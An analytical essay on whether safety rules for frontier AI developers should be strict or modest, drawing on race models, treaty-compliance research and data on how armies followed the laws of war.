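# Ideal and obeyable safety norms for competing AI developers

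## Strict rules, modest rules and the race between AI developers

People who want safety rules for the most powerful AI systems disagree about how strict those rules should be. Some hold that a rule should state what would make the technology safe, however heavy the burden on the companies and governments that build it. Others reply that developers racing each other ignore such rules, and that a modest rule they will follow does more good.

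Under the strict kind of rule, a developer may not train a model until it has shown that the risks are low. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, has proposed a version of this rule in a public statement with 71,390 signatures. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically useful work. The ban would last until the public strongly supported the work and a "broad scientific consensus" held that developers would do it safely and keep the result under control. A company that obeyed would have to give up its most ambitious projects, perhaps for many years, with no date for resuming them. If every developer obeyed, nobody would build superintelligence before scientists broadly agreed that it was safe, and the remaining danger would be that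 the scientists were wrong.

The modest kind of rule requires a developer to publish an assessment of the risks. One such rule is already law in California, under *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53), from 2025. A large developer must publish a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, follow that document, and release summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. These duties take some staff time and cause some embarrassment. They do not limit how much risk a developer may take, so a company could truthfully report that a model is dangerous and still release it, if its own document permitted that. If every developer obeyed, outsiders would know more, and any gain in safety would depend on how they used that knowledge. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

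People can support both strict and modest rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews an essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes both risk-assessment requirements and a speed limit on development. But political effort is limited, and the two camps disagree about where to direct it.

Both rules are aimed at frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. California's SB 53 defines them as developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Before the law made it a duty, most of these companies already had a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what protections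 each one calls for. These policies use if-then reasoning. For example, if a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, then certain safeguards must be in place before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published fairly detailed frameworks by the time of the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

### Obeying a rule and changing something

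A norm is a standard of conduct that others expect an actor to follow, whether or not it is law. An ideal norm is as strict as its supporters think necessary to keep risk acceptably low, regardless of the burden on those who must follow it. An obeyable norm is one that a self-interested, competing actor would probably follow, given the existing enforcement. Enforcement means any penalty that courts, rivals, customers or the public impose on violators. The same norm can therefore be obeyable in a country with strong courts but not in one without them.

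Compliance is how closely an actor's behavior matches what a rule requires. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) takes its definition from the political scientist Oran Young and warns that a badly designed agreement can have high compliance but little effect on the problem. Depth is how far a rule requires actors to depart from what they would have done without it, a measure from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). Effectiveness is how much the rule reduces the harm it was made to reduce.

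Suppose cars on a certain road travel at 70 miles an hour. If the authorities set the limit at 70, every driver complies, but nobody slows down and the crashes continue as before. If they set it at 55 and drivers slow to 65, the road becomes safer even though every driver is breaking the law.

Real cases of both kinds exist. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) describes whaling treaties that for most of their history set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect, although it later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures, and the treaties changed almost nothing. Los Angeles violated American clean-air law for decades, yet the number of days a year on which its ozone exceeded the limit fell from as many as 180 in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Raustiala admits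 that other causes may have contributed, but few people would say that the law had no effect.

Raustiala counts a rule as effective if it observably changes behaviour in the way its makers wanted. This standard is easier to meet than reducing harm, and more practical, because nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a rule prevented. Most of the evidence on AI rules is therefore about what companies did.

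### Two developers in a race

Companies have reasons to be cautious even when they compete, because customers avoid products they know to be unsafe, courts award damages, and regulators step in. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) credits these pressures with keeping drug companies from racing to the bottom, but explains why they may be weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so it has reason to give too little weight to the largest disasters.

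Racing makes this worse because caution takes time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which each competitor's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. Cutting safety raises a competitor's chance of winning, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs.

An example with invented numbers shows how the trap works. Two equally able developers, A and B, compete for a market. The first to reach it gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Each either takes care or cuts corners. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one cuts corners, it wins 90% of the time. A winner that took care causes no disaster, but a winner that cut corners has a 20% chance of causing one, which would make the market worthless to everyone. The table gives the average payoffs, with A's first.

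| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 50, 50 | 10, 72 |
| **A cuts corners** | 72, 10 | 40, 40 |

If B takes care, A gets 72 by cutting corners and 50 by taking care. (The 72 is a 90% chance of winning times an 80% chance of no disaster, times 100.) If B cuts corners, A gets 40 by cutting corners and 10 by taking care. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cut corners and get 40, when they could have had 50 each by taking care. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies that name to the AI industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, likewise says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

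A regulator could make care the better choice for a developer, whatever its rival did, by reliably catching corner-cutting and imposing a fine of 31.

The size of the risk also affects whether a developer should cut corners. If the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 20%, cutting corners against a careful rival yields 45, which is less than the 50 from taking care. Against a rival that cuts corners, doing the same is still better, yielding 25 instead of 10. Each developer now wants to do whatever the other does. With these payoffs, cutting corners is always the better choice below a risk of about 44%, and taking care is always better above 80%. Between those levels, both developers may end up taking care or both may end up cutting corners. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same three zones in a far richer model, where two firms adjust their speed continuously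 while safety research advances at a steady rate. Part of the disagreement over strict rules is therefore about how large the risk is. Under the payoffs here, a developer that puts the risk at 5% would cut corners whatever its rival did, while one that puts it at 60% would do what it expected its rival to do.

Not every model gives such a hopeful result for high risks. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe is. A careful developer suffers the disaster even if its rival causes it, so the size of the disaster may hardly affect its choice, but the fear of coming second still does. The result depends on whether one developer's restraint lowers the total risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have some reason to think it does, because the rival also wants to survive and may not race at full speed.

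### When rivals can see each other's caution

The 20% table describes a single race with no later consequences, so seeing that B is careful does not give A a reason to be careful too. A learns only that it can get 72 by not being careful. The situation is different when the same rivals meet repeatedly and can respond in kind, which is the subject of the theory of repeated games.

At a risk of 50%, if A cannot see what B is doing, taking care is A's better choice only if it is more than 75% confident that B is taking care too. If A can go first and be seen at the same risk, it does not have to guess, because B does best by matching A's caution. B welcomes A's pause because it can then slow down too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described himself as this sort of rival. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked him in January 2026 whether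 he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, based on this exchange, firms that can immediately see each other stop do not push the technology past a certain threshold, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too. When news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are also outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects the other of being a fanatic who will race regardless. At intermediate levels of trust, quicker detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, so more transparency is not always better.

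In a later paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can keep their strongest systems in-house for a time, which fits AI closely. They show that the longer this lag, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder mutual restraint becomes. California's SB 53 covers systems in internal use, but only partly addresses this problem. Large developers send summaries of the risks from those systems to a state office, but the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so rivals don't learn what the state does.

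All this assumes that people in a race reason like the players in the models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more, but added to that player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round, which suggests that corner-cutting by one competitor encourages it in the other. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, after the planned tests had found nothing. The setback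 also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about shared disasters.

### Companies and states

The table treats A and B as companies, which care about revenue, investors and reputation, and whose staff may care about much else. A government can also fine a company or close it down. States have no such authority above them. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), they care mainly about survival, prosperity and their position among other states. Raustiala stresses that international rules bind only governments that consent to them. Governments can therefore comply well by agreeing to very little. This is one source of the selection effect, the distortion that arises because actors tend to accept rules they would have followed anyway.

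Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, argue that a pause can nonetheless serve a state's self-interest if the state is worried enough about losing control of AI. They also allow for unequal rivals, which the table above does not. In that case, the leading state may prefer to pause, while the lagging state races because it sees its only chance to catch up.

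States also shape the race between companies, and sometimes discourage caution. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the view that a government should avoid slowing its own developers with rules so that it can reach human-level AI first. Governments are also customers. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The Defense Department cut its use of the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of the same concerns, but other companies would have learned that refusing such uses can lose them government business.

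### Three claims in one

The case for modest rules usually arrives as a single thought, and it contains three claims that need different evidence.

One complaint is that actors disobey strict rules. Evidence for this would be cases where an actor accepted a strict rule, then broke or abandoned it once it became burdensome. Anthropic's promise to pause, which it later dropped, may be one such case. Evidence against it would be a strict rule that rivals kept even when they could have gained by cheating. A state's refusal to sign a treaty is not evidence either way, because the state has not disobeyed anything. It supports a separate complaint, that strict rules are hard to adopt.

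Another claim is that actors obey modest rules. This can be false, although it sounds almost true by definition. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily adopted frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. If companies that would otherwise have stayed silent publish accurately and on time, that would support the claim. Publication by companies that were already doing it would show very little, just as a speed limit of 70 shows little about obedience on a road where people already drive at 70.

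The last claim, that modest rules reduce risk more, does not follow from the other two. It depends on whether risk is lower when people follow a modest rule than when they break a strict one. The drivers who slowed to 65 under a limit of 55 show how a strict rule can reduce risk more even when people break it.

The comparison with driving makes strict rules look more effective than they are in a race, though. Each driver who slows down makes the road a little safer, whereas in a race the danger comes mostly from whoever is in front. In the first table, the chance of disaster is 20% if both developers cut corners, 18% if only one takes care, and zero if both take care. So if only one developer obeys a strict rule, the risk falls by just a tenth, and that developer loses most of its market. This seems a better argument for modest rules than simply saying that people break strict ones.

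It does not show that modest rules work. Two developers who both publish honest risk assessments and both cut corners are still at 20%. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* makes this objection, saying that what the law requires and what the risk demands "are not close to each other". Defenders answer that the benefit comes later. The Carnegie Endowment report values voluntary commitments partly as a way to test and build agreement on a framework that regulators could adopt. This prediction can be checked. It would gain support if a developer delayed a model because it would have had to publish a bad result, or if a legislature tightened a modest rule after seeing what companies disclosed. Years of punctual reports with no change in what companies build would count against it, as would politicians using a modest law as an excuse for not passing a stronger one.

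## How strict a rule can be before obedience fails

Suppose ten developers differ in how much they will spend on safety before they ignore a rule. The least willing will spend up to 0.1, the next up to 0.2, and so on up to 1.0, and each unit of spending produces one unit of safety. A regulator sets a single standard for all of them. Developers willing to spend enough to meet the standard meet it exactly, and the others spend nothing on safety.

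At a standard of 0.1, all ten developers obey, but they supply a total of only 1.0. At 0.9, just two obey, for a total of 1.8. The regulator does best at 0.5, which six developers obey, or at 0.6, which five obey. Both give a total of 3.0. So a rule that half the developers ignore can produce three times the total of one that they all follow. A regulator who cared only about compliance would choose 0.1, which ties with 1.0 as the worst of the ten standards.

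If enforcement raises every developer's tolerance by 0.3, the best standard becomes 0.7, which seven developers obey, and the total is 4.9. Most of this gain comes from enforcement rather than the stricter standard, since a standard of 0.5 would already give 4.5 with the same enforcement.

Enforcement costs money too. *Pigou, Becker and the Regulation of Punishment-Proof Firms* (Davidson, Martin and Wilson, 2012) models firms whose compliance costs differ, much as the ten developers' do, so that only the high-cost firms evade. Under its rule, the regulator should deter another evader only if the harm from that firm's evasion exceeds its expected fine by more than the cost of deterring it, so some evasion is not worth stopping.

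W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser advised in 1979 that an agency without the resources to enforce a standard fully should usually set a less strict one than it would if it could make every firm comply. Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, showed that this advice depends on how the penalty is structured. Viscusi and Zeckhauser had assumed a lump-sum penalty, which is the same whether a firm narrowly misses the standard or ignores it, so firms have no reason to comply partially.

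If the penalty grows with the shortfall, a developer that cannot meet the standard may still do all it can bear, like a driver who slows to 65 under a limit of 55. The total then keeps rising with the standard and reaches 5.5 when the standard is 1.0, although nine of the ten developers are breaking the rule. Much of the case for modest rules therefore depends on what a developer does once it has given up on complying. That makes the case stronger for pauses than for security. A pause is close to all or nothing, because a company that keeps training its next model has not partly paused. Security spending can be partial, and a company that falls short of a demanding security standard may still do more than an easy one would have required.

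The example also assumes that each developer's tolerance is unaffected by what the others do, which is wrong in a race. Suppose each developer that ignores the rule lowers the tolerance of all the others by 0.05, because they now have a less careful rival to keep up with. At a standard of 0.6, five developers ignore the rule immediately. This lowers the tolerance of the other five by 0.25, and only two of them can still tolerate the standard. The three new defections lower tolerance further, so one of those two ignores the rule as well, and then the other does. The best standard is now 0.3, and the total is only 1.8.

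The table gives total safety under each of these assumptions.

| Standard | Disobedient developers do nothing | The same, with enforcement | Disobedient developers do what they can | Each defection discourages the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 0 |

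The last two columns cover the same ten companies. In the last column, the best standard is 0.3, close to the 0.1 that everyone obeys. In the column before it, the total keeps rising until the standard reaches 1.0, which only one developer fully meets.

### When one careless developer is enough

Adding up the developers' safety makes sense for harms made up of many separate incidents, such as fraud or faulty code. Other harms depend on the least careful developer. For example, someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one AI model that will give it.

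In that case the industry is only as safe as its laxest member. A standard of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.1. Under any stricter standard, the least willing developer does nothing, so the level is zero whatever the other nine do. The best standard is therefore the strictest one that all ten will follow, which is 0.4 with the enforcement described above. A regulator with a small budget should spend it on the least willing developer, because raising that developer's tolerance from 0.1 to 0.2 would allow a standard of 0.2 and double the industry's safety level.

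Some precautions achieve nothing until they are good enough. For example, half-secured servers may not keep out a competent spy. Suppose that safety below 0.7 prevents no harm. The standard of 0.5, which looked best before, would then be worthless even if all ten developers obeyed it. The regulator should choose 0.7, which four developers obey, for a total of 2.8 units of effective safety.

The hardest case combines the two, so that one careless developer is enough to cause the harm and anything below 0.7 is useless. No single standard then works until the least willing developer's tolerance rises by 0.6, twice the increase that the enforcement above achieved. People who think that any one company could cause a catastrophe, and that no half-measure would stop it, believe something like this. They have good reason to find modest rules pointless, but on the same assumptions a strict rule works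 only with enough enforcement to make the least willing developer comply, in whatever country it operates.

I suspect that many quarrels over how strict AI rules should be are really quarrels over which of these pictures is right.

### Why deeper agreements are harder to keep

The ten developers' tolerances were assumed, but Downs and colleagues suggest where such a limit might come from. In their model, two states that each charge tariffs of 100% consider a treaty to cut both by the same amount. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would gain most by keeping its own tariff high while the other complied. If one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of periods, and both return to their old tariffs.

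A cheat therefore makes a one-time gain and then loses the treaty's benefits for as long as the punishment lasts. The model uses a discount factor of 0.95, so a benefit next period is worth 95% of the same benefit now. In present value, the cheat loses 0.95 of a period's benefits if the punishment lasts one period, 1.85 periods' benefits if it lasts two, and 19 if it never ends. The treaty holds as long as the gain from cheating is no larger than this loss.

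Deeper cuts increase both the treaty's benefits and the temptation to cheat, but the temptation grows faster. The formula in the paper's appendix implies that the gain from cheating rises with the square of the cut, while the benefit of a small cut rises roughly in proportion to it. Deterring cheating on a 5% cut takes two periods of punishment, so the gain from cheating must be worth between 0.95 and 1.85 periods of the treaty's benefits. At a cut of 37.19%, the gain is worth 19 periods, and even endless punishment only just deters cheating. Both states would prefer a deeper treaty if both kept it, but they have no way to enforce one.

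The 37.19% figure depends on the values chosen for the example and can't be used to draw conclusions about real tariffs. The link between depth and the punishment required does carry over.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance each period that the AI race will end before the next. Its discount factor is then at most 0.5, so endless punishment would hurt it no more than losing a single period's benefits. Even the 5% cut would barely be sustainable. Developers who expect the race to end soon have little to fear from later retaliation, so reciprocity alone is unlikely to make them obey more than a weak rule.

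Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, counts fines, withheld loans and exclusion from other agreements as punishments, along with retaliation in kind. He stresses that the punishment has to outweigh what the cheat gained, whether or not it looks fair. He also warns that when states cannot see clearly whether a violation has happened, automatic retaliation can set off a series of reprisals even if no one has cheated. He thinks it is better to demand more evidence before punishing, and then to punish harder.

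Governments do not always want strong punishments either. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade treaty from 1947 until the 1990s, had notoriously weak ones. Downs suggests that leaders of member countries wanted penalties strong enough to stop constant cheating but weak enough to let them protect an industry in a severe recession, when free trade would hurt them most politically. An escape clause could also have allowed such protection, but leaders could not specify in advance when they would need it, and they feared that rivals would abuse a clause anyone could invoke at will.

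### What a good record can hide

If strict agreements need strong punishments, and punishments are hard to arrange, governments can instead sign agreements that require little. Downs and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money.

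She has overlooked the programme. Orchestras with little time to rehearse choose easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, because nobody wants to be embarrassed in public. To learn anything from the mistakes, she would have to account for how difficult the music was.

Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating a text that they expect everyone to break. A high rate of compliance without enforcement could therefore mean either that states keep whatever promises they make or that they only make promises that need no enforcement. The compliance rate is the same in both cases, but the prospects for a strict rule are much better in the first. To account for this selection effect, Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's depth, which is how much it demands of the states that sign it.

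The members of a Mediterranean pollution plan that some scholars had admired reached agreement by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and they attached no enforcement to the remaining targets. Pollution kept increasing, though an observer who counted only violations might have thought well of the plan.

Proponents of this argument admit that a treaty's depth can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe what states would have done without it. They suggest using the situation at the time of signing, or the trend before it, as a stand-in. Either can mislead when the world changes for other reasons. For example, some nuclear treaties of the late Cold War made deep cuts with little enforcement, but the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time.

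An AI developer that writes its own safety framework decides how difficult its promises are to keep and how precisely to word them, so keeping them is weak evidence that it would obey a rule it had not chosen.

### Confusion or cheating?

All this assumes that actors break rules because they benefit from doing so. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, reject this assumption. Political scientists call their position the managerial school. They hold that states usually intend to keep their treaties, for three reasons. Officials don't have time to reconsider whether every obligation is worth keeping, so they follow the established rule. States also help write the treaties they join, so the treaties reflect at least some of their interests. And most governments feel bound by what they have signed.

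On this view, most apparent violations have more innocent causes. Sometimes the text is unclear. GATT prohibited import quotas, so when American steelmakers wanted protection, the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily." Lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke the rule. Sometimes a state lacks the means to comply. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% must change the behaviour of power stations and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors and money. Big changes also take time, so a state may look like a violator when it is only partway to complying. The usual remedies are clearer texts, technical help, openness about what each party is doing, and patience, rather than punishment.

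If this is right, the ten-developer example misdescribes the problem. A developer might fail to meet a strict standard because nobody had explained it or because the developer did not know how to meet it. A strict rule could then work if it was clear and developers had help and enough time to comply. This is somewhat plausible for AI, where even willing developers may not know how to show that a model is safe.

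Chayes and Chayes also worry less about cascades than the last column of the table would suggest. They accept that a treaty might collapse once violations reach a critical mass, but they expect most states to keep complying even when many others do not. They compare treaties to American highways, where average speeds run perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police are content with that. They care about keeping violations at a level the parties can accept.

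Chayes and Chayes argue that nobody can measure the general rate of compliance because nobody knows how to count it. For example, it is unclear whether Iraq's steady respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should offset its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore call the tendency to comply an assumption that is useful to people who want to improve compliance, not a finding. Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good, which Chayes and Chayes say nobody can show.

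The sharpest reply is that confusion and incapacity can be deliberate. Downs observes that negotiators often leave a text vague because they cannot agree on anything clearer, and that a state can plead ambiguity to cover a violation. Capacity is also partly a choice, since governments find the staff and money for oversight when voters are angry enough. This suggests testing whether a state will clarify the rule as soon as the problem comes to light. An honestly confused state should be glad to do so, whereas one that wanted the vagueness will stall. The same test would work on an AI company accused of breaking its own framework.

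The history of oil tankers lets us compare the two explanations directly. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Inspectors found this very hard to measure, and tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 the international shipping organisation required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that the water never mixed with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet nearly every owner installed them.

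Chayes and Chayes emphasise that authorities could easily check whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fines. I think both are right, because port officials had to be able to detect a violation and also act on it. The case counts against the view that strictness is what causes disobedience, since owners complied with an expensive requirement that was easy to check but ignored a limit that nobody could check.

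Downs also reports a broader test, done with colleagues, of the fifty multilateral environmental agreements in a United Nations register that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, and five were too vague to classify. The other ten named a specific sanction or sanctioning procedure, fines, or enforcement through domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement for depth and enforcement and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

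That strong correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that enforcement is irrelevant, but it does not show that enforcement produces obedience. The researchers estimated an agreement's depth from how much behaviour had changed since signing, a measure that Downs calls "admittedly crude." It mixes what the agreement required with what it achieved, and it includes changes that would have happened without the agreement. The correlation might arise because enforcement makes agreements work, or because governments that are serious about a problem both act on it and agree to penalties.

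A better test would compare equally deep agreements with and without enforcement, but Downs concedes that there are too few to compare. He relies instead on examples such as the ambitious but weakly enforced agreements of eleven international fisheries commissions, which states often violated. These examples fit his theory, but there are not enough of them to show whether it is correct.

### Fewer members or lighter duties

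A regulator with legal power over all ten developers can impose a standard on them, but an international agreement has to attract members first, and a strict standard may deter them from joining.

Many economic models of environmental treaties assume that member countries choose the targets that are best for them as a group. Those targets are ambitious, so each country is tempted to stay out and benefit from the others' cuts, and the treaty ends up small. *Modesty pays* (Finus 2004) instead allows members to agree on weaker targets, which can attract so many more countries that total pollution falls further and the world is better off, though still short of the ideal. The published version, *Modesty may pay!* (Finus and Maus), reaches the same conclusion. This result is probably the best theoretical support for modest rules, because it concerns outcomes and not just obedience. However, it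 assumes that countries keep to the modest targets once they have joined, which is the point in dispute.

*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* complicates this choice by considering how long agreements last. It contrasts lasting agreements in which a few countries commit to a lot with short-lived ones in which many countries commit to little. A modest AI accord would be of little use if it lapsed before the dangerous systems arrived, however many countries had signed it.

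An alternative is to start with a small group that accepts strict terms and let others in later. Downs compared fourteen environmental agreements that began with broad membership and weak obligations with seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The typical strict agreement achieved significantly more, even after allowing for size, and nearly a third of the broad ones seem to have achieved nothing. The strict agreements also grew by an average of 308%, though seven is a small sample and a group that starts small can easily grow by a large percentage. Countries that start a strict agreement are presumably also the most committed to its aims. Still, the result suggests that strict terms need not permanently deter other countries from joining.

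Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off between broad membership and strict rules often comes from an unstated assumption that every member must do the same thing. A reluctant member weakens a standard that binds everyone, but if members can take on different duties, the willing ones have no reason to relax theirs when a reluctant one joins.

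His example has five states. Without a treaty, four would emit one unit of pollution each and the fifth would emit two, for a total of 6. One of the four proposes a treaty. If it covers only those four, the proposer emits 0.465 and its three partners emit 0.333 each, while the fifth state still emits 2, so the total is 3.465. If the treaty includes the fifth state, that state cuts only to 1.34, a much smaller proportional cut than the others make. But its cut makes the treaty more valuable to the proposer's three partners, who will now accept a limit of 0.11 each in return. The total falls to 2.182, so the broader treaty also achieves deeper cuts overall.

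If the regulator could ask each of the ten developers for exactly what it would bear, the total would be 5.5 with no enforcement, against 3.0 under the best single standard. In a related result, *The Cost-Effective Choice of Policy Instruments to Cap Aggregate Emissions* finds that the cheapest programme for polluting firms sets a separate standard for each firm and enforces it perfectly. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, also doubt the usual trade-off between depth and participation, but because they think it too simple to treat depth as a single quantity when agreements can be demanding in some respects and lenient in others.

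Gilligan does not claim that his model covers every kind of bargaining, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that the treaty fails if any invited state refuses it. Without that condition, the fifth state would prefer to stay out and keep polluting while benefiting from the others' restraint. In practice, a reluctant country can often do this.

Tailored duties raise two further problems for AI. First, the regulator would have to know what each developer could bear, and every developer would have a reason to claim that it could bear very little. Second, a state that cuts its pollution further than its neighbours still gets cleaner air, but a developer that accepts heavier duties than its rivals may lose the lead to one of them, and a less safe company would then be building the most dangerous systems.

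## Laws of war: which rules armies followed

Countries at war don't trust each other, and no police force can make them follow the rules they agreed on in peacetime. Even so, they have kept some of those rules while breaking others, often in the same war and against the same enemy.

The political scientists Morrow and Jo (2006), in *Compliance with the Laws of War*, tried to measure which rules armies followed in the twentieth century's wars between states. They split each war into pairs of enemies and recorded how each side treated the other on nine issues. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one observation, and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another. Troops under an ally's command count as the ally's, so Portugal's soldiers in that war count as British.

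Morrow explained the scoring in a draft of a later book, included in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar series at New York University. Researchers searched histories and press reports for violations and scored how serious and how frequent they were. They then sorted each side's conduct into four levels. Full compliance means that no source reports a violation. High compliance allows minor violations or occasional serious ones, and low compliance means frequent serious ones. Noncompliance means that serious violations were so common that the rule hardly mattered. Of the 947 observations that Morrow treats as based on evidence, 41% show full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% noncompliance.

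The evidence is often thin, and some scores rest on a single sentence in one source. If a side returned very few prisoners after heavy fighting, the researchers took this as a sign that it had killed prisoners or refused to take any. Where they found no evidence, they used a standard guess. They assumed occasional serious violations against civilians, prisoners and the wounded, because even well-disciplined armies commit some. They assumed no use of gas, because other scholars had investigated reports of it so thoroughly that a lack of evidence probably meant nobody had used it.

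### From gas to civilians

The table covers eight of the nine issues. Morrow analyses the ninth, declarations of war, separately because a country can break that rule only at the start of a war and its enemy cannot respond in kind. The last column adds the two sides' levels, so 2 means both fully complied and 8 means both ignored the rule.

| Issue | Pairs of enemies | Pairs in which neither side broke the rules | Average combined score |
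|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 77% | 2.49 |
| Ceasefires | 34 | 38% | 3.29 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 24% | 3.56 |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 25% | 3.39 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 3% | 4.18 |
| Treatment of the wounded | 59 | 3% | 4.24 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 7% | 4.64 |
| Civilians | 90 | 2% | 5.09 |

The order follows Morrow's ranking, which adjusts for factors such as the intensity of the war, so conduct at sea comes above bombing despite a slightly worse raw score.

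The gas rule ranks first partly because of the method. Morrow and Jo left countries with no air force out of the figures on bombing, but they counted countries with no gas as obeying the gas rule, because they reasoned that those countries could have made some. Their guesses about missing evidence also lower the scores in the bottom rows. Gas still ranks first and civilians last when Morrow drops most of the guesses, but the 77% probably overstates how well countries obeyed the gas rule.

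How strict the rules sound does not easily explain this order, since the rule on gas bans all use and has the best record. Legal force does not explain it either. No treaty on bombing cities ever came into force, so the researchers judged air forces by a 1938 draft that nobody signed. Air forces followed that draft better than armies followed the treaties on prisoners.

Morrow attributes this to differences in who can break each rule. A soldier cannot use gas unless commanders hand it out. Breaking a ceasefire, sinking a merchant ship or bombing a town usually takes an officer's decision. But anyone with a rifle can kill a prisoner or rob a farmer.

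Violations by individuals matter because they spread. Morrow, in *Order within Anarchy* (2014), describes an American medic who put on a red cross and rescued a wounded man in front of German lines while most of the Germans held their fire. In the Pacific, another medic carried a carbine and refused to wear a red cross because he thought it would only make him a target for the Japanese. Morrow says that by arming himself, he broke the law too. Soldiers who expect the enemy to break the rules protect themselves by breaking them first. A few undisciplined men can create that expectation even if both governments want the rule to hold, because the other side often can't tell whether a violation was ordered or was an individual's crime.

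This explanation fits the order well, but the order could also arise because civilians are the people least able to retaliate. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study of civilian targeting, argues that outsiders can partly make up for this, because states spare civilians more when they expect other countries to coerce them if they do not.

Central control can also make violations worse, because a government that can keep a weapon out of use can also order its use everywhere. When individuals committed the violations, their side reached the second level of compliance in 67% of cases and fell to the lowest in only 1%. When the violations were state policy, the figures were 42% and 20%. In the nine pairs where both sides broke the rule on gas, the average combined score was 5.89, worse than for any other issue where both sides broke the rules.

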